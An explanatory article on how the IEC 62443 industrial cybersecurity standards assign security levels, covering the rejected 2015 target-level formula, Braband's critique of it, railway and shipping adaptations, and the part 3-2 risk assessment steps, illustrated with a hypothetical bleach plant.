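An attacker who finds a flaw in the login program needs neither a password nor a second factor. ISA's Part 4-1 therefore covers the supplier's work over the whole life of a product, from security requirements and design through coding rules and testing to defect handling, security updates and the end of support. It applies only to those who develop and maintain products, and a draft amendment, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), still excludes integrators and users.

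Part 4-1 rates a supplier's maturity in four steps. At the first, the supplier improvises product development, often without documentation. At the second, it has written procedures. At the third, it can show that its staff follow them across the organisation, and at the fourth, it measures the results and improves the procedures. A similar four-step scale applies to firms that install and maintain control systems. CENELEC's *CLC IEC/TS 62443-6-1:2024* (2024) gives examples of the evidence an evaluator can expect from these firms at each step.

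Attacker classes would work badly here. A coding flaw can't be assigned to one class, because a flaw that only a specialist could find becomes usable by almost anyone once somebody publishes a tool for it. A supplier also tends to have one development department and one way of handling reported defects, whatever level its customers ask for. It makes more sense to judge a supplier by whether it reliably finds and fixes flaws than by which attackers its programmers had in mind.

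The separation has a drawback that safety integrity levels (SILs) avoid. A safety function with a higher SIL needs stricter development methods as well as a lower failure rate, but Part 4-1 sets the same process requirements for a simple SL1 sensor as for an SL4 firewall. The firewall's extra functions need extra code, which creates more places for flaws, yet Part 4-1 doesn't require developers to write that code more carefully.

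CENELEC's drafts would introduce some grading through three "security test grades". The first consists of 11 test modules, mostly automated scans that tools run without logging in. The second adds six in which the tools log in, and the third adds four with more manual or customized work. Only the third requires experienced people to try to break into the component by hand.

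## 2014 to 2020: the dispute over calculating a target level

In 2013, part 3-3 listed functions for every security level, but no published part of the series explained how an asset owner should choose a level. Part 3-2 was meant to explain this, but the committee didn't finish it until 2020. A draft from August 2015 let the owner calculate the target level (SL-T) from estimates of how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. The draft failed its vote. A German railway guideline of the same year started from the attacker instead. The 2020 edition of part 3-2 requires a target level but prescribes no formula for it.

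### The formula of 2015

*Zones and Conduits*, a post on Dale Peterson's website, describes a draft of part 3-2 that listed the tasks in a risk assessment but gave owners little information on how to do them. The August 2015 draft added a worked calculation, which Braband (2016) sets out and criticizes in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*.

The owner first rates the likelihood of a threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Multiplying the two ratings gives the risk:

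R = likelihood × impact

The draft set the tolerable risk at 4. Dividing R by this number gives the "cyber security risk reduction factor" (CRRF), and the target level follows from it:

CRRF = R / 4

SL-T = min{4, ⌊CRRF − 1/4⌋}

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and "min" caps the result at 4. Suppose the bleach plant's owner considers an attack through the controllers that releases chlorine gas. The owner rates the impact as critical (5) and the likelihood as possible (3), so R is 15 and the CRRF is 3.75. Subtracting 0.25 gives 3.5, which rounds down to SL3.

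The quarter changes the result only when R is a multiple of 4. For a risk of 4, which the draft treats as tolerable, it lowers the result from SL1 to 0, meaning no requirements.

The table gives R and the resulting level for every combination.

| Impact | Remote (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Certain (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (1) | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 5 → 1 |
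| Minor (2) | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 8 → 1 | 10 → 2 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 9 → 2 | 12 → 2 | 15 → 3 |
| Major (4) | 4 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 12 → 2 | 16 → 3 | 20 → 4 |
| Critical (5) | 5 → 1 | 10 → 2 | 15 → 3 | 20 → 4 | 25 → 4 |

R is the product of two whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it can take only 14 values. Braband also discusses 7 and 17, which are not among them. He uses 17 to show that two risks in the matrix's highest category can get different levels, since 16 gives SL3 and 17 would give SL4. A risk of 20, which can occur, shows the same thing because it also gives SL4.

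In the bottom row, which covers the worst accidents, the level equals the likelihood rating until it reaches the cap. The target for these accidents therefore depends entirely on the owner's estimate of how likely an attack is, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it.

The draft presented the matrix and the formula only as examples. Braband acknowledges this but thinks the description of the process made them at least a blueprint. He is probably right, because an owner with no method of their own would copy the one in the standard.

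### How well Braband's objections hold up

Braband complains that the draft gave no reason for setting the tolerable risk at 4. The target levels depend heavily on this number. If an owner sets it at 8, the highest possible risk, 25, gives only 25/8 − 1/4 = 2.875, so no zone needs more than SL2. If the owner sets it at 2, every risk of 9 or more needs SL4. That covers 11 of the 25 combinations, compared with three when the tolerable risk is 4.

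Safety engineers also have to decide what risk to tolerate, so the lack of a derivation is not a fault in itself. But a plant's neighbours can understand and object to a limit of one gas release in 1,000 years, whereas a risk of 4 has no meaning to them outside the matrix.

The ratings are also only ranks. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Braband suggests replacing the numbers with letters and asks what B × C would be. Braband also asks why the ranks should be multiplied instead of added.

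The size of the error from multiplying ranks depends on the quantities they represent. Suppose each step up in likelihood makes an attack ten times as frequent, from once in 100,000 years to once in ten years, and each step up in impact makes the loss ten times as large, from $10,000 to $100 million. A "certain" but trivial attack then costs $1,000 a year on average, and so does a "possible" attack with moderate impact. The formula gives the trivial attack SL1 (R = 5) and the moderate one SL2 (R = 9). On this scale, adding the ranks would correctly treat the two attacks alike, though multiplying them never puts equal risks more than one level apart.

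Uneven scales can cause larger errors. Braband shows that in failure analysis, where engineers also multiply ranks, two scenarios with the same product can differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000. The international standard for failure analysis now includes a warning about this.

Braband also objects that the formula produces one number, while a target level should be a vector of seven. The draft didn't explain how to turn the number into a vector. Using the same number for all seven entries would give the bleach plant's controllers (3,3,3,3,3,3,3), so the owner would have to protect a recipe from disclosure even though it isn't secret.

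The owner can repair this flaw fairly easily by sorting the threats under the seven headings, calculating a level for each threat, and taking the highest level under each heading. The *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023) from the railway operators' groups EUG, EULYNX, OCORA and RCA later used this method with its own levels.

The meaning of the levels is much harder to repair. The other parts of the series define a level by the attacker it should resist, but the formula turns a level into an amount of risk reduction. Braband points out that the draft didn't explain how the two definitions are related, and it is easy to construct cases where they conflict.

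If the operators of the bleach plant are certain to mistype a set point eventually, and the consequences would be major, R is 20 and the formula requires SL4, the level for highly motivated attackers with extended resources. But a typing error is a clear case for SL1, which covers only accidents and casual misuse. Some SL4 functions would help, such as approval by two people, but a second login factor on the internal network would not. If the owner rates an attack by a foreign intelligence service as remote in likelihood but critical in consequence, R is 5 and the formula requires only SL1.

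Adding functions reduces risk only if they affect the threat in question, and the committee had assigned functions to levels with attackers in mind. The formula therefore can't be defended on the grounds that more functions reduce more risk, whoever the attacker is. This objection alone was a good reason to reject the formula.

Braband also objects that the formula gives level 0 for eight of the 25 combinations, including a major accident with remote likelihood. He argues that a safety-related system must always withstand operator error and foreseeable misuse, so it needs at least SL1. Meeting SL1 would not be very expensive for railways. In 2017 Braband counted 41 requirements at SL1 (the usual count is 37). Existing railway safety standards directly covered over half of them, and common practice covered about another quarter.

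The draft did not pass its vote, and the committee had to restart the work. Braband says the proposal failed because it fitted badly with the rest of the series and had theoretical flaws, but he was one of its critics and cites no comments from voters. ISA Europe (2017) still expected the standard to appear that year, but the committee did not finish it until 2020.

### Raising the level until the risk is tolerable

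Braband wanted to drop the multiplication but keep the risk matrix, because security assessors already used it widely. In his alternative, a safety system starts with SL1 under every heading. The assessors place each threat in the matrix, assuming that all SL1 functions are in place. If a threat is still in a cell that the organisation doesn't tolerate, they raise the level under the headings that matter for that threat and reassess everything.

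He gives an example with three threats. An unlikely attack with minor impact is acceptable at the start. An unlikely attack with major impact exploits weaknesses in logins and user rights, so the assessors raise those two headings and get (2,2,1,1,1,1,1). A likely attack with moderate impact depends on altered data. The assessors find level 2 for integrity too low for this attack and raise it to 3, which gives (2,2,3,1,1,1,1). The 2015 formula would have given the three threats levels 0, 1 and 2, but would not have determined which headings those levels applied to.

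Braband's procedure makes people think about how an attack works. He called the draft's formula dangerous because it spared users that thinking and suggested an accuracy it didn't have. But his own procedure also relies on an estimate that is hard to check. Assessors have to judge how far the additional functions at level 3 reduce the likelihood of a particular attack, and there was no experimental evidence to base that judgment on.

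### The German railway guideline

In October 2015, two months after the draft, Germany's electrical standards commission issued DIN VDE V 0831-104, a pre-standard for railway signalling. Until then, German signalling standards had addressed security almost entirely by protecting communication, according to DIN's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2015). The new guideline covers malicious attacks more generally and adopts the security levels, zones and conduits of IEC 62443, according to VDE Verlag's *DIN VDE V 0831-104* (2015).

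The method, which Braband describes in detail, avoids estimating how likely an attack is. Assessors first decide whether a zone or conduit faces malicious attacks at all. If it doesn't, it gets SL1 under every heading. If it does, they score the resources and know-how of each attacker they consider realistic.

| Score | Resources (R) | Know-how (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | Common |
| 3 | Medium | System-specific |
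| 4 | Extended | Extended |

The scores describe the attackers the railway expects, not the abilities a successful attack would require. Common Criteria evaluators score those abilities instead, but they have a finished product to test.

A second table combines the two scores into a preliminary security level (PSL).

| | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **K2** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **K3** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
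| **K4** | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In eight of the nine cells, the preliminary level is the higher of the two scores. The exception is an expert with few resources (K4, R2), who gets 3 instead of 4. A wealthy attacker with only common know-how still gets 4, because the guideline assumes they can buy the missing skills.

The bleach plant's dismissed engineer has low resources and either system-specific or extended know-how, and both combinations give level 3 in this table. If a zone faces several kinds of attacker, the highest preliminary level applies.

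The assessors can then lower the level because of three circumstances, each of which counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't:

| Variable | Counts as 1 if |
|---|---|
| ORT (location) | The attacker has to be on site |
| NAC (traceability) | Investigators can trace the attack and identify the attacker |
| POT (potential damage) | The attack has little or no effect on safety |

SL = PSL − max{ORT, NAC, POT}

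The formula uses the largest of the three values, not their sum, so the level falls by at most one even if all three circumstances apply. The preliminary level is at least 2, so the final level is at least 1. A remote, anonymous attack that endangers trains gets no reduction because the guideline treats it as the worst case.

The guideline also rates motivation from low to high, but doesn't use it directly in the calculation, because an attacker's motivation depends on where the attack has to take place and on the chance of being identified. Climbing into a railway building and risking a court case takes much more determination than attacking anonymously from home. Scoring motivation separately would therefore count those two factors twice.

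Strictly, the assessors would have to determine a level for each of the seven headings. Braband instead proposes SL1 for confidentiality and availability, because they have little effect on railway safety, and one shared level for the other five, because they depend on one another. This reduces the thousands of possible vectors to four, one for each level. A zone at SL3, for example, gets (3,3,3,1,3,3,1), and a zone at SL1 gets 1 under every heading.

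### An example: a trackside cabinet

A hypothetical small station on a branch line has a trackside cabinet containing a controller that sets the signals and points. The controller receives commands over a dedicated cable from the interlocking, the system that stops two trains from getting conflicting routes. The cabinet has no internet connection and no camera.

The operator considers four kinds of attacker realistic. EUG, EULYNX, OCORA and RCA, which reuse the German table, have published scores for each kind.

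| Attacker | Know-how | Resources | Preliminary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Criminal organisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lone hacker | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Insider | 4 | 2 | 3 |

All four lead to level 3. An attacker has to reach the cabinet or its cable, so ORT is 1. Without a camera, investigators would probably not identify anyone, so NAC is 0. A false signal could cause a collision, so POT is 0. The final level is 3 − max{1, 0, 0} = 2, and the vector is (2,2,2,1,2,2,1).

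A camera would raise NAC to 1 but leave the result unchanged, because the reduction is already at its maximum. With a mobile data link for remote maintenance, an attacker no longer has to be on site, so ORT falls to 0 and the cabinet needs (3,3,3,1,3,3,1). That seems sensible, since SL3 is the lowest level at which part 3-3 requires a second login factor for access from untrusted networks.

If the operator also expects a government agency with extended know-how and resources, the preliminary level rises to 4. The original cabinet would then need SL3, even though its equipment has not changed. Choosing which attackers to expect therefore matters about as much as estimating the likelihood did in the 2015 draft. Braband assigns this decision to the railway operator and the safety authority.

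### Where the guideline is weak

The reduction for location is plausible because an attacker on site can usually reach only one place at a time and risks getting caught. However, Braband himself notes that a large railway has tens of thousands of kilometres of track and cannot afford to protect all of it against physical access. An attacker may therefore only need to walk along the line to get on site.

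Lowering the level may make even less sense for an insider. The technician who maintains the cabinet has a key and a good reason to be there, yet the formula lowers the level for this attacker too. EUG, EULYNX, OCORA and RCA warn that insiders need separate treatment because some IEC 62443 measures don't work against people who already have access.

Traceability deters only attackers who fear the consequences. A furious former employee, or a foreign agency whose staff the courts cannot reach, may not care about being identified. A high chance of identification can keep casual attackers away, but the most determined remain, and a lower level is a mistake against them. The European groups kept only the reduction for location.

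Fixing availability at SL1, the lowest level, is also debatable. It makes sense if the only concern is safety, because trains can stop when the signalling fails. But Braband writes that almost all successful attacks on railways had so far been denial-of-service attacks, which target availability and interrupt operations without causing accidents. A railway that also cares about punctuality would need a higher level.

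Braband concedes that critics could say the method concentrates too much on what the attacker can do, without working through all attack scenarios or all aspects of security. He therefore combines it with the risk matrix. The assessors start with a vector based on the attacker, such as (3,3,3,1,3,3,1), and then check whether the scenarios that endanger safety are tolerable. If one isn't, either they misjudged the level or the scenario involves something other than safety, such as damage to the company's reputation after a data leak. For such a scenario, they add requirements outside the safety case.

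The check catches some mistakes in choosing a level, but the guideline still keeps IEC 62443's untested assumption that an SL3 system resists an attacker with scores of 3.

### The settlement of 2020

ISA published part 3-2 in February 2020, and the IEC followed in June. ISA (2020) states at the start of its introduction that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because systems present different risks and organisations tolerate different amounts of risk.

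The target level itself is compulsory. Establishing one for each zone and conduit is part of the standard's scope, and requirement ZCR 5.6, "Determine SL-T", puts it into practice. The guidance under that requirement leaves the method open. It appears in full in SAC/TC 124's *工业自动化和控制系统安全 系统设计的安全风险评估* (2023), the draft of a Chinese national standard identical to the IEC edition. The text says that there is no prescribed method for establishing a target level and mentions three that organisations use:

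- basing the level on the gap between the risk without countermeasures and the tolerable risk
- choosing it from the definitions of the four levels
- starting from a reasonable estimate, or from none, and raising the level until the risk matrix shows a tolerable risk

The last of these closely resembles Braband's alternative. The first keeps the idea behind the 2015 draft, but without its formula.

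The edition answers some of Braband's objections better than others. IEC now defines tolerable risk as whatever level an organisation considers acceptable, rather than fixing it at 4. Annex B still offers risk matrices as examples, but none of those in the Chinese text multiplies ranks. Most use words such as "low" and "high". One numbers its cells from 1 to 12 and uses each number once, so the numbers only put the risks in order.

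Multiplying the annex's ranks could give badly wrong results. In the Chinese text, one example matrix assigns 5 to the highest likelihood, but the likelihood scale that follows assigns 1 to "certain" and 5 to "rare".

The target may be a vector or a single value, so owners can still specify one number for all seven headings. The guidance refers them to part 3-3 for a discussion of vectors.

Annex A returns to defining levels by the attacker. It repeats the four definitions and explains that a target level means the owner or system integrator has decided, through a risk assessment, to protect a zone against that level of threat. But Annex A is informative, meaning it explains the standard without adding requirements, and the main text still allows owners to derive a level from a risk gap. The standard formally defines a security level as a "measure of confidence" that a zone or conduit is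 free from vulnerabilities and works as intended, with no mention of attackers or risk reduction.

ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) describes the resulting standard as one that "defines what to do, but not how to do it". The earlier draft had drawn much the same complaint in the post on Peterson's website. The alliance presents the omission as normal for a standard of this kind, and after the failed vote, a version that left out the method was probably the only one that could get a majority.

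Equally compliant owners can reach different targets for the same plant. Suppose three owners assess the risk that the dismissed engineer causes a gas release at the bleach plant. The first rates the attack as critical but unlikely, keeps using the 2015 formula to measure the risk gap, and gets SL2. The second looks at the engineer's knowledge of control systems and chooses SL3. The third starts at SL1, raises authentication and use control to 2, finds the remaining risk tolerable, and stops at (2,2,1,1,1,1,1).

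A supplier who receives only the target level can't tell which of these methods produced it. The 2020 edition requires the owner to document the expected threats and the tolerable risk along with the target, so a supplier who receives the whole specification can at least see which attackers the owner considered.

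## Since 2020: how plants and sectors assign target levels

Part 3-2 sets the order in which an asset owner assesses a plant, but not how to turn the findings into a target level (SL-T). The procedure is still spreading, and Singapore Standards eShop's *SS IEC 62443-3-2:2026* (2026) lists a new national edition with the same scope. Owners take their targets from attacker tables, company risk matrices, safety studies or fixed minimums, and some sectors have started to make part of the decision for them.

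### The assessment, step by step

The standard groups its requirements under seven headings, numbered ZCR 1 to ZCR 7 for "zone and conduit requirement".

| Step | What the asset owner does |
|---|---|
| ZCR 1 | Identifies the system, its boundary and every way into it |
| ZCR 2 | Makes an initial risk assessment |
| ZCR 3 | Divides the system into zones and conduits |
| ZCR 4 | Compares the initial risk with the tolerable risk |
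| ZCR 5 | Assesses each zone and conduit in detail and sets its target level |
| ZCR 6 | Documents the requirements, assumptions and constraints |
| ZCR 7 | Approves the result |

The bleach plant shows how this works. All ratings, costs and frequencies in the example are invented for illustration.

Under ZCR 1, the owner finds three ways into the control equipment: the link to the office, the supplier's remote login, and a laptop that technicians plug into the controllers and the safety system to reprogram them. None of the plant's network drawings show the laptop.

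The initial assessment (ZCR 2) is a screening exercise. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance explains that it sets the likelihood of a successful attack to one, so only the consequences count. In an example scale that the alliance reproduces from the standard, severity A includes a death or an outage of more than seven days at one site. B includes a major injury, an outage of less than two days or a cost above $5 million, and C covers first aid and small losses. A chlorine release that kills somebody is an A. If an attacker wiping the control-room computers would stop the plant for four days and cost it $6 million, the owner goes by the cost and chooses B, because the scale has no category for a four-day outage.

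The division into zones (ZCR 3) follows the plant's original plan, except that the laptop now gets its own zone. This is because the standard has a separate clause on temporarily connected devices.

ZCR 4 lets an owner skip the detailed assessment if the initial risk is already tolerable. The alliance thinks this is unlikely unless the consequences are minor. The owner can't skip the assessment here because someone could die.

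The detailed assessment (ZCR 5) has thirteen steps, which the owner repeats for each zone and conduit. For the controllers, they go as follows:

- **5.1 to 5.3:** The owner lists the threats (the dismissed engineer, an infected laptop), the weaknesses (a supplier login with only a password) and the harm. The standard separates the consequence, such as a gas release, from its impact, such as two deaths.
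- **5.4 and 5.5:** The owner estimates how often an attack would succeed without countermeasures, say once in 20 years, and combines this with the impact to get the unmitigated risk.
- **5.6:** The owner sets the target level.
- **5.7:** If the unmitigated risk is tolerable, the owner can stop and document the result.
- **5.8 to 5.11:** Otherwise, the owner takes the existing firewall and locks into account, estimates the risk again and compares what is left with the tolerable risk.
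- **5.12 and 5.13:** The remaining risk is still too high, so the owner adds a second login factor for the supplier, reassesses, and documents the result.

The loop ends when the remaining risk is tolerable, which may not be when the zone reaches its target. But the alliance's guide presumes that no further action is necessary once a zone's capability matches its target level. An owner who relies on this could stop at SL3 without checking whether the dismissed engineer can still get in.

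The rating also depends on the definition of unmitigated risk. IEC defines it as the risk before any cyber security countermeasures, while the alliance's guide ignores safeguards of every kind. The plant's safety system is a safeguard but not a cyber security countermeasure. If the owner counts it, an attacker in the control room can stop production but can't release gas, so the control room is rated B. Otherwise it is rated A, like the controllers.

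The owner counts the safety system when assessing the control room, because the conduit between them only carries readings outward. For the controllers the owner ignores it, because one infected laptop could reach both. Choosing levels from the attacker definitions then gives these targets:

| Zone | Severity | Main attacker expected | Target (FR1 to FR7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | B | Criminals using ready-made ransomware | (2,2,2,1,2,2,2) |
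| Controllers | A | Dismissed engineer | (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) |
| Safety system | A | Dismissed engineer | (3,3,3,1,3,1,3) |

The engineer doesn't match any of the attackers described in the level definitions, so the owner has based the target level on the engineer's skills. The control room gets a 2 for response to events, as its staff are most likely to notice an attack. The safety system gets a 3 for restricted data flow because that level includes the ability to isolate a zone completely, and this zone can work without a connection to the others.

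The vectors leave much of the design undecided. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), a paper on deriving network access rules from threat assessments, points out that security levels "do not by themselves select a rule". A level of 2 for restricted data flow means the firewall must be able to block everything the owner hasn't allowed. Somebody still has to decide that the control room, but not the office, may change the chlorine set point.

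Under ZCR 6, all this goes into a requirements specification, along with expected threats, tolerable risk, legal duties and assumptions such as a locked controller room. ZCR 7 requires the asset owner to approve it, so the supplier who did the analysis can't also accept the risk on the plant's behalf. The alliance recommends that the assessment be repeated at set intervals by a team that includes at least one senior person who doesn't run or maintain the plant.

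### How owners arrive at the number

The quickest method is to look up the expected attacker in a table, but the result depends on which table the owner uses. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a product help page, puts "Cybercrime, Hacker" at SL2, hacktivists and terrorists at SL3 and nation states at SL4, whereas the railway guideline of EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA puts a criminal organisation at level 3 before any reduction. Schneider's table has no row for the dismissed engineer either.

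Larger companies usually have a risk matrix already, and managers like to see cyber risk on the same scale as fire or equipment failure. *Applied Risk Management*, a guide from the German machine builders' association VDMA, walks owners through assets, threats, impact ratings and residual risk in this way. The following table combines the example matrix and likelihood scale that the alliance reproduces from the standard.

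| Successful attacks | Severity A | Severity B | Severity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain: more than once in 10 years | High | High | Medium-high |
| Likely: once in 10 to 1,000 years | High | Medium-high | Medium |
| Possible: once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-low |
| Unlikely: once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Remote: less than once in 100,000 years | Medium-low | Low | Low |

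The alliance sets the target by counting how many rows the owner has to move down the table to reach a tolerable risk. It assumes that each security level makes a successful attack about ten times rarer. Suppose the bleach plant tolerates a risk of "medium-low" at most. An attack on the controllers has severity A and an estimated frequency of once in 20 years, which counts as "likely". The owner has to move down three rows to "remote", so the target is SL3.

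The arithmetic gives a target of SL4 instead. Three levels make the attack 10³ = 1,000 times rarer, or once in 20,000 years, which is only "unlikely" and leaves the risk at "medium". The owner needs a fourth level to reach once in 200,000 years. The answers differ because the "likely" row spans a factor of 100, so one tenfold step may not be enough to leave it.

The method is even less accurate for ransomware in the control room. If an unprotected control room would suffer such an attack once in five years, with severity B, the owner must reduce the frequency to below once in 10,000 years. SL3 would reduce it only to once in 5,000 years, so the target becomes SL4. But the attackers are criminals using bought software, for whom the definitions suggest SL2.

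The alliance calls the tenfold step "nominal" and offers no data for it. The step resembles the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs), where each level represents a tenfold lower failure rate, but the security lists can't support that interpretation. In CENELEC's draft, four of the seven headings list the same component functions at SL3 and SL4. Under those headings, raising a component's rating from SL3 to SL4 would count as a tenfold reduction in attacks even though the component gained no functions. The rejected 2015 formula had the same weakness, although it multiplied ranks instead of using powers of ten.

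The confusion between the two meanings of a level also persists in current guidance. *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, which the industrial security company Dragos updated in August 2025, describes the levels as steps of increasing potential risk reduction. The guide's next sentence describes them as qualitative and defined from an attacker's perspective.

### Starting from the safety study

Chemical plants already study what can go wrong through process hazard analysis (PHA), in which a team goes through the plant section by section, asks what happens if, for example, flow is too high or too low, and lists the safeguards. A "cyber PHA" uses similar worksheets. ISA's technical report on safety and security describes a version in which the team selects a zone and one device in it, records a threat and what its consequences would be without countermeasures, notes the required security level, and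 then checks whether existing countermeasures make the risk tolerable.

This has an advantage over filling in a general risk matrix because the people who know which valve is dangerous take part, and they describe an accident before anybody rates it. But the team still has to enter a likelihood on the worksheet, and process engineers have no better data on attackers than anyone else.

Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone avoid that estimate in their book *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*. Their reviewers take each accident from the existing study and ask whether an attacker could both cause it and defeat every safeguard through the network. If any safeguard is purely mechanical, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, they exclude the accident. If an attacker could defeat them all, the reviewers either add a safeguard that no command can switch off or set a target level based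 on the accident's severity. The alliance calls this method of assigning targets rigorous but ranks it below a full detailed assessment because it leaves out likelihood.

At the bleach plant, reviewers would find that both the controller and the safety system run on software, so the gas release would stay on the list. The owner could remove it by drawing the chlorine for each batch from a small vessel that holds less than the caustic soda can absorb. No command could then cause a gas release, whatever the controllers' security level.

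Fixed rules need the least analysis. In 2017, Braband reported a proposal to include all SL1 requirements in the specification of every safety-related signalling system, and ISASecure recommends SL2 as a minimum for components. A fixed rule spares small owners an assessment they may do badly. It works better as a minimum than as a target because it does not depend on what the equipment controls or who can reach it.

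### Automating the choice

Factories that often rearrange their production lines would have to repeat the assessment each time, so Marco Ehrlich, a German automation researcher, tried to automate it. Ehrlich, Bröring and colleagues proposed a method for assigning the target level in 2023, and Ehrlich (2024) built it into a complete system in *Method for Information and Process Modelling*.

The method uses two public catalogues. MITRE ATT&CK lists techniques that attackers have used against control systems and measures against each one. Intel's Threat Agent Library describes 22 types of people who might cause harm, including their skills and resources. An expert assigns skills and resources to each technique, and a matrix turns the pair into a security level. The software then finds the measures that counter the technique and the matching IEC 62443 requirements. If several techniques lead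 to the same requirement, the highest level applies.

Ehrlich demonstrates this with Triton, malware that attacked the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. He rates its attackers as having "adept" skills and the resources of an organisation, which gives level 3. One of their techniques was to search the network for other devices. The listed measure against this is a fixed network configuration. It corresponds to the requirement to switch off unneeded functions and services (SR 7.7), which therefore gets a target of 3.

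An owner can see where the number in this example comes from. But part 3-3 already requires SR 7.7 at SL1 and adds nothing to it at higher levels, so a target of 3 changes nothing in the plant. Searching a network also takes little skill. The 3 describes the group behind Triton, and the same technique would get a lower level if the expert had pictured a hobbyist.

Others have made some of the matrix's judgements differently. Ehrlich assigns SL2 to the dismissed engineer, an adept individual, while the German railway guideline assigns level 3. Ehrlich reserves SL4 for attackers who have both adept skills and a government's resources, while the German guideline also gives its highest level to rich attackers with common know-how. Software is useful for making such choices consistently across assessments, but it can't determine which matrix is right.

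Ehrlich tested the whole system on a production line in Lemgo that makes small LEGO figures and includes a laser engraver. He acted as the asset owner. For comparison, two outside consultants, each with more than ten years' experience, assessed the same line using their usual method. Ehrlich, Lukas and colleagues (2024) presented the comparison at a conference.

| | Consultants | Software |
|---|---|---|
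| Time | 19 hours, including the owner's 10 | Under 10 seconds |
| Technical findings compared | 5 | 2 |
| Devices affected | 7 | 2 |
| Risk ratings | Medium | Very high |
| Set a target level | No | Yes |

The ten seconds don't include preparing the knowledge base and the digital description of the plant. Ehrlich considers the results comparable in quality and attributes the missing findings to the software's narrower scope, since it only examined devices classed as suitable for safety functions. That scope excluded the laser controller, which is a serious gap for a system meant to protect safety. The consultants found that someone on the network could change the controller's settings without logging in and start the laser while people were in danger.

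The test gives no evidence of whether the software sets good targets, because the consultants set none. They also didn't divide the line into zones, although they criticised its flat network. Their work covered nine of the 32 individual requirements in part 3-2. One test line can't represent industry, but the consultants were experienced and free to choose their own method, and they produced a list of weaknesses without a security level. A published list of targets would point an attacker to the weakest zone, so plant owners have good reason to keep theirs private, and even this small view of ordinary practice is informative.

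### Rules for railways, ships and hazardous sites

In July 2021, CENELEC published TS 50701, a technical specification that adapts IEC 62443 for European railways. In a presentation, the leader of the follow-up project gave July 2025 as the planned date for an international standard, IEC 63452 (Benoliel, 2023), but that date has slipped. *Release Note Cybersecurity Specification V1.1* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's railway research partnership, gives the end of 2026 as the expected date. The catalogue entry for IEC and CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2025) lists the European edition as unpublished and dates it 15 February 2027. Until the standard is published, the 2023 edition of TS 50701 is the one to use.

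DIN's draft standard *Railway applications* takes its security models and risk assessment process from IEC 62443. A railway that follows it therefore uses security levels defined by the attacker a system must resist, but still has to choose which levels to target.

Europe's Rail wants more of that choice to be made jointly. It publishes specifications for what components, communication links and shared security services must do, and it expects them to reduce operator-specific requirements "to a minimum" (*Cybersecurity specifications explanatory note*, 2025).

 

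According to the same note, manufacturers and operators have endorsed the specifications. A supplier can then build one signalling controller for many railways instead of meeting a different vector for each.

These lists are based on a shared risk assessment that starts with consequences. Europe's Rail's *Initial Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the worst impact of a successful attack on confidentiality, integrity, availability, authenticity and proof of who did what. For each, it compares several categories of damage and uses the highest rating.

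Europe's Rail's *Detailed Risk Assessment* (2026), new in version 1.1, refers to a guideline derived from the attacker-based guideline of 2023. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERORAT Guideline* (2025) lists only one table, which matches security work to the phases of a railway project, so attacker scoring is at least no longer prominent.

Shipping has gone further towards fixed lists, so the shipowner doesn't have to describe an attacker or choose a level. The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members set technical rules for most of the world's cargo ships, applies its requirements UR E26 and UR E27 to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. E26 covers the ship as a whole and E27 its onboard systems. E27 requires 30 security functions for all covered systems, largely taken from part 3-3, and 11 more for systems that connect to untrusted networks.

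The additional functions include a second login factor for people who connect over an untrusted network, which part 3-3 requires only at SL3 and above. The list omits many other SL3 functions, so it matches none of the four levels. The list depends mainly on how exposed a system is, which a surveyor can check on board much more easily than an attacker's motivation.

British sites that handle large quantities of dangerous substances must show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Following the regulator's guidance, OG-0086, helps them do this. *Cyber security in industry*, a set of slides from the Institute of Measurement and Control, explains that the guidance refers to IEC 62443 as the applicable international standard. An SL3 target can therefore support a site's case, but the site must still answer the legal question of whether further protection would be reasonable.

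### Should the level follow the consequence?

In November 2025, River Caudle argued that security levels should depend on the consequences of an attack, because the damage is the same whoever the attacker is. Caudle sells a method built on this view, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

Chlorine is equally poisonous whether a teenager or a foreign agency opened the valve. Engineers can calculate how much gas would escape and how far it would drift, but nobody can calculate how many people want to release it. The calculation also stays valid as long as the plant keeps the same tanks, but attackers change faster than that. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that the differences in capability between nation states and others can shrink over time, so a target level chosen for today's criminals may be too low long before the controllers wear out.

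Low estimates of likelihood can also make the worst accidents look tolerable. In the example matrix above, a fatal attack that the owner rates as "remote" is a "medium-low" risk, which the bleach plant tolerates without countermeasures. Waterfall Security, which sells protection for industrial networks, criticizes the standard's examples for this in *Cybersecurity in Power Generation* (2024) and proposes a consequence-driven initial assessment for power plants.

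The risk assessment does consider consequences, which is the usual reply to Caudle's criticism. The initial assessment considers nothing else, and step 5.3 examines consequences again for each zone. But the guidance allows an owner to choose the target from the four level definitions, which don't mention consequences. Two zones that the same engineer could attack can then get the same target, even if one controls chlorine and the other controls the car park lights. Caudle's criticism applies to owners who choose this way, but not to those who use a risk matrix or a hazard analysis.

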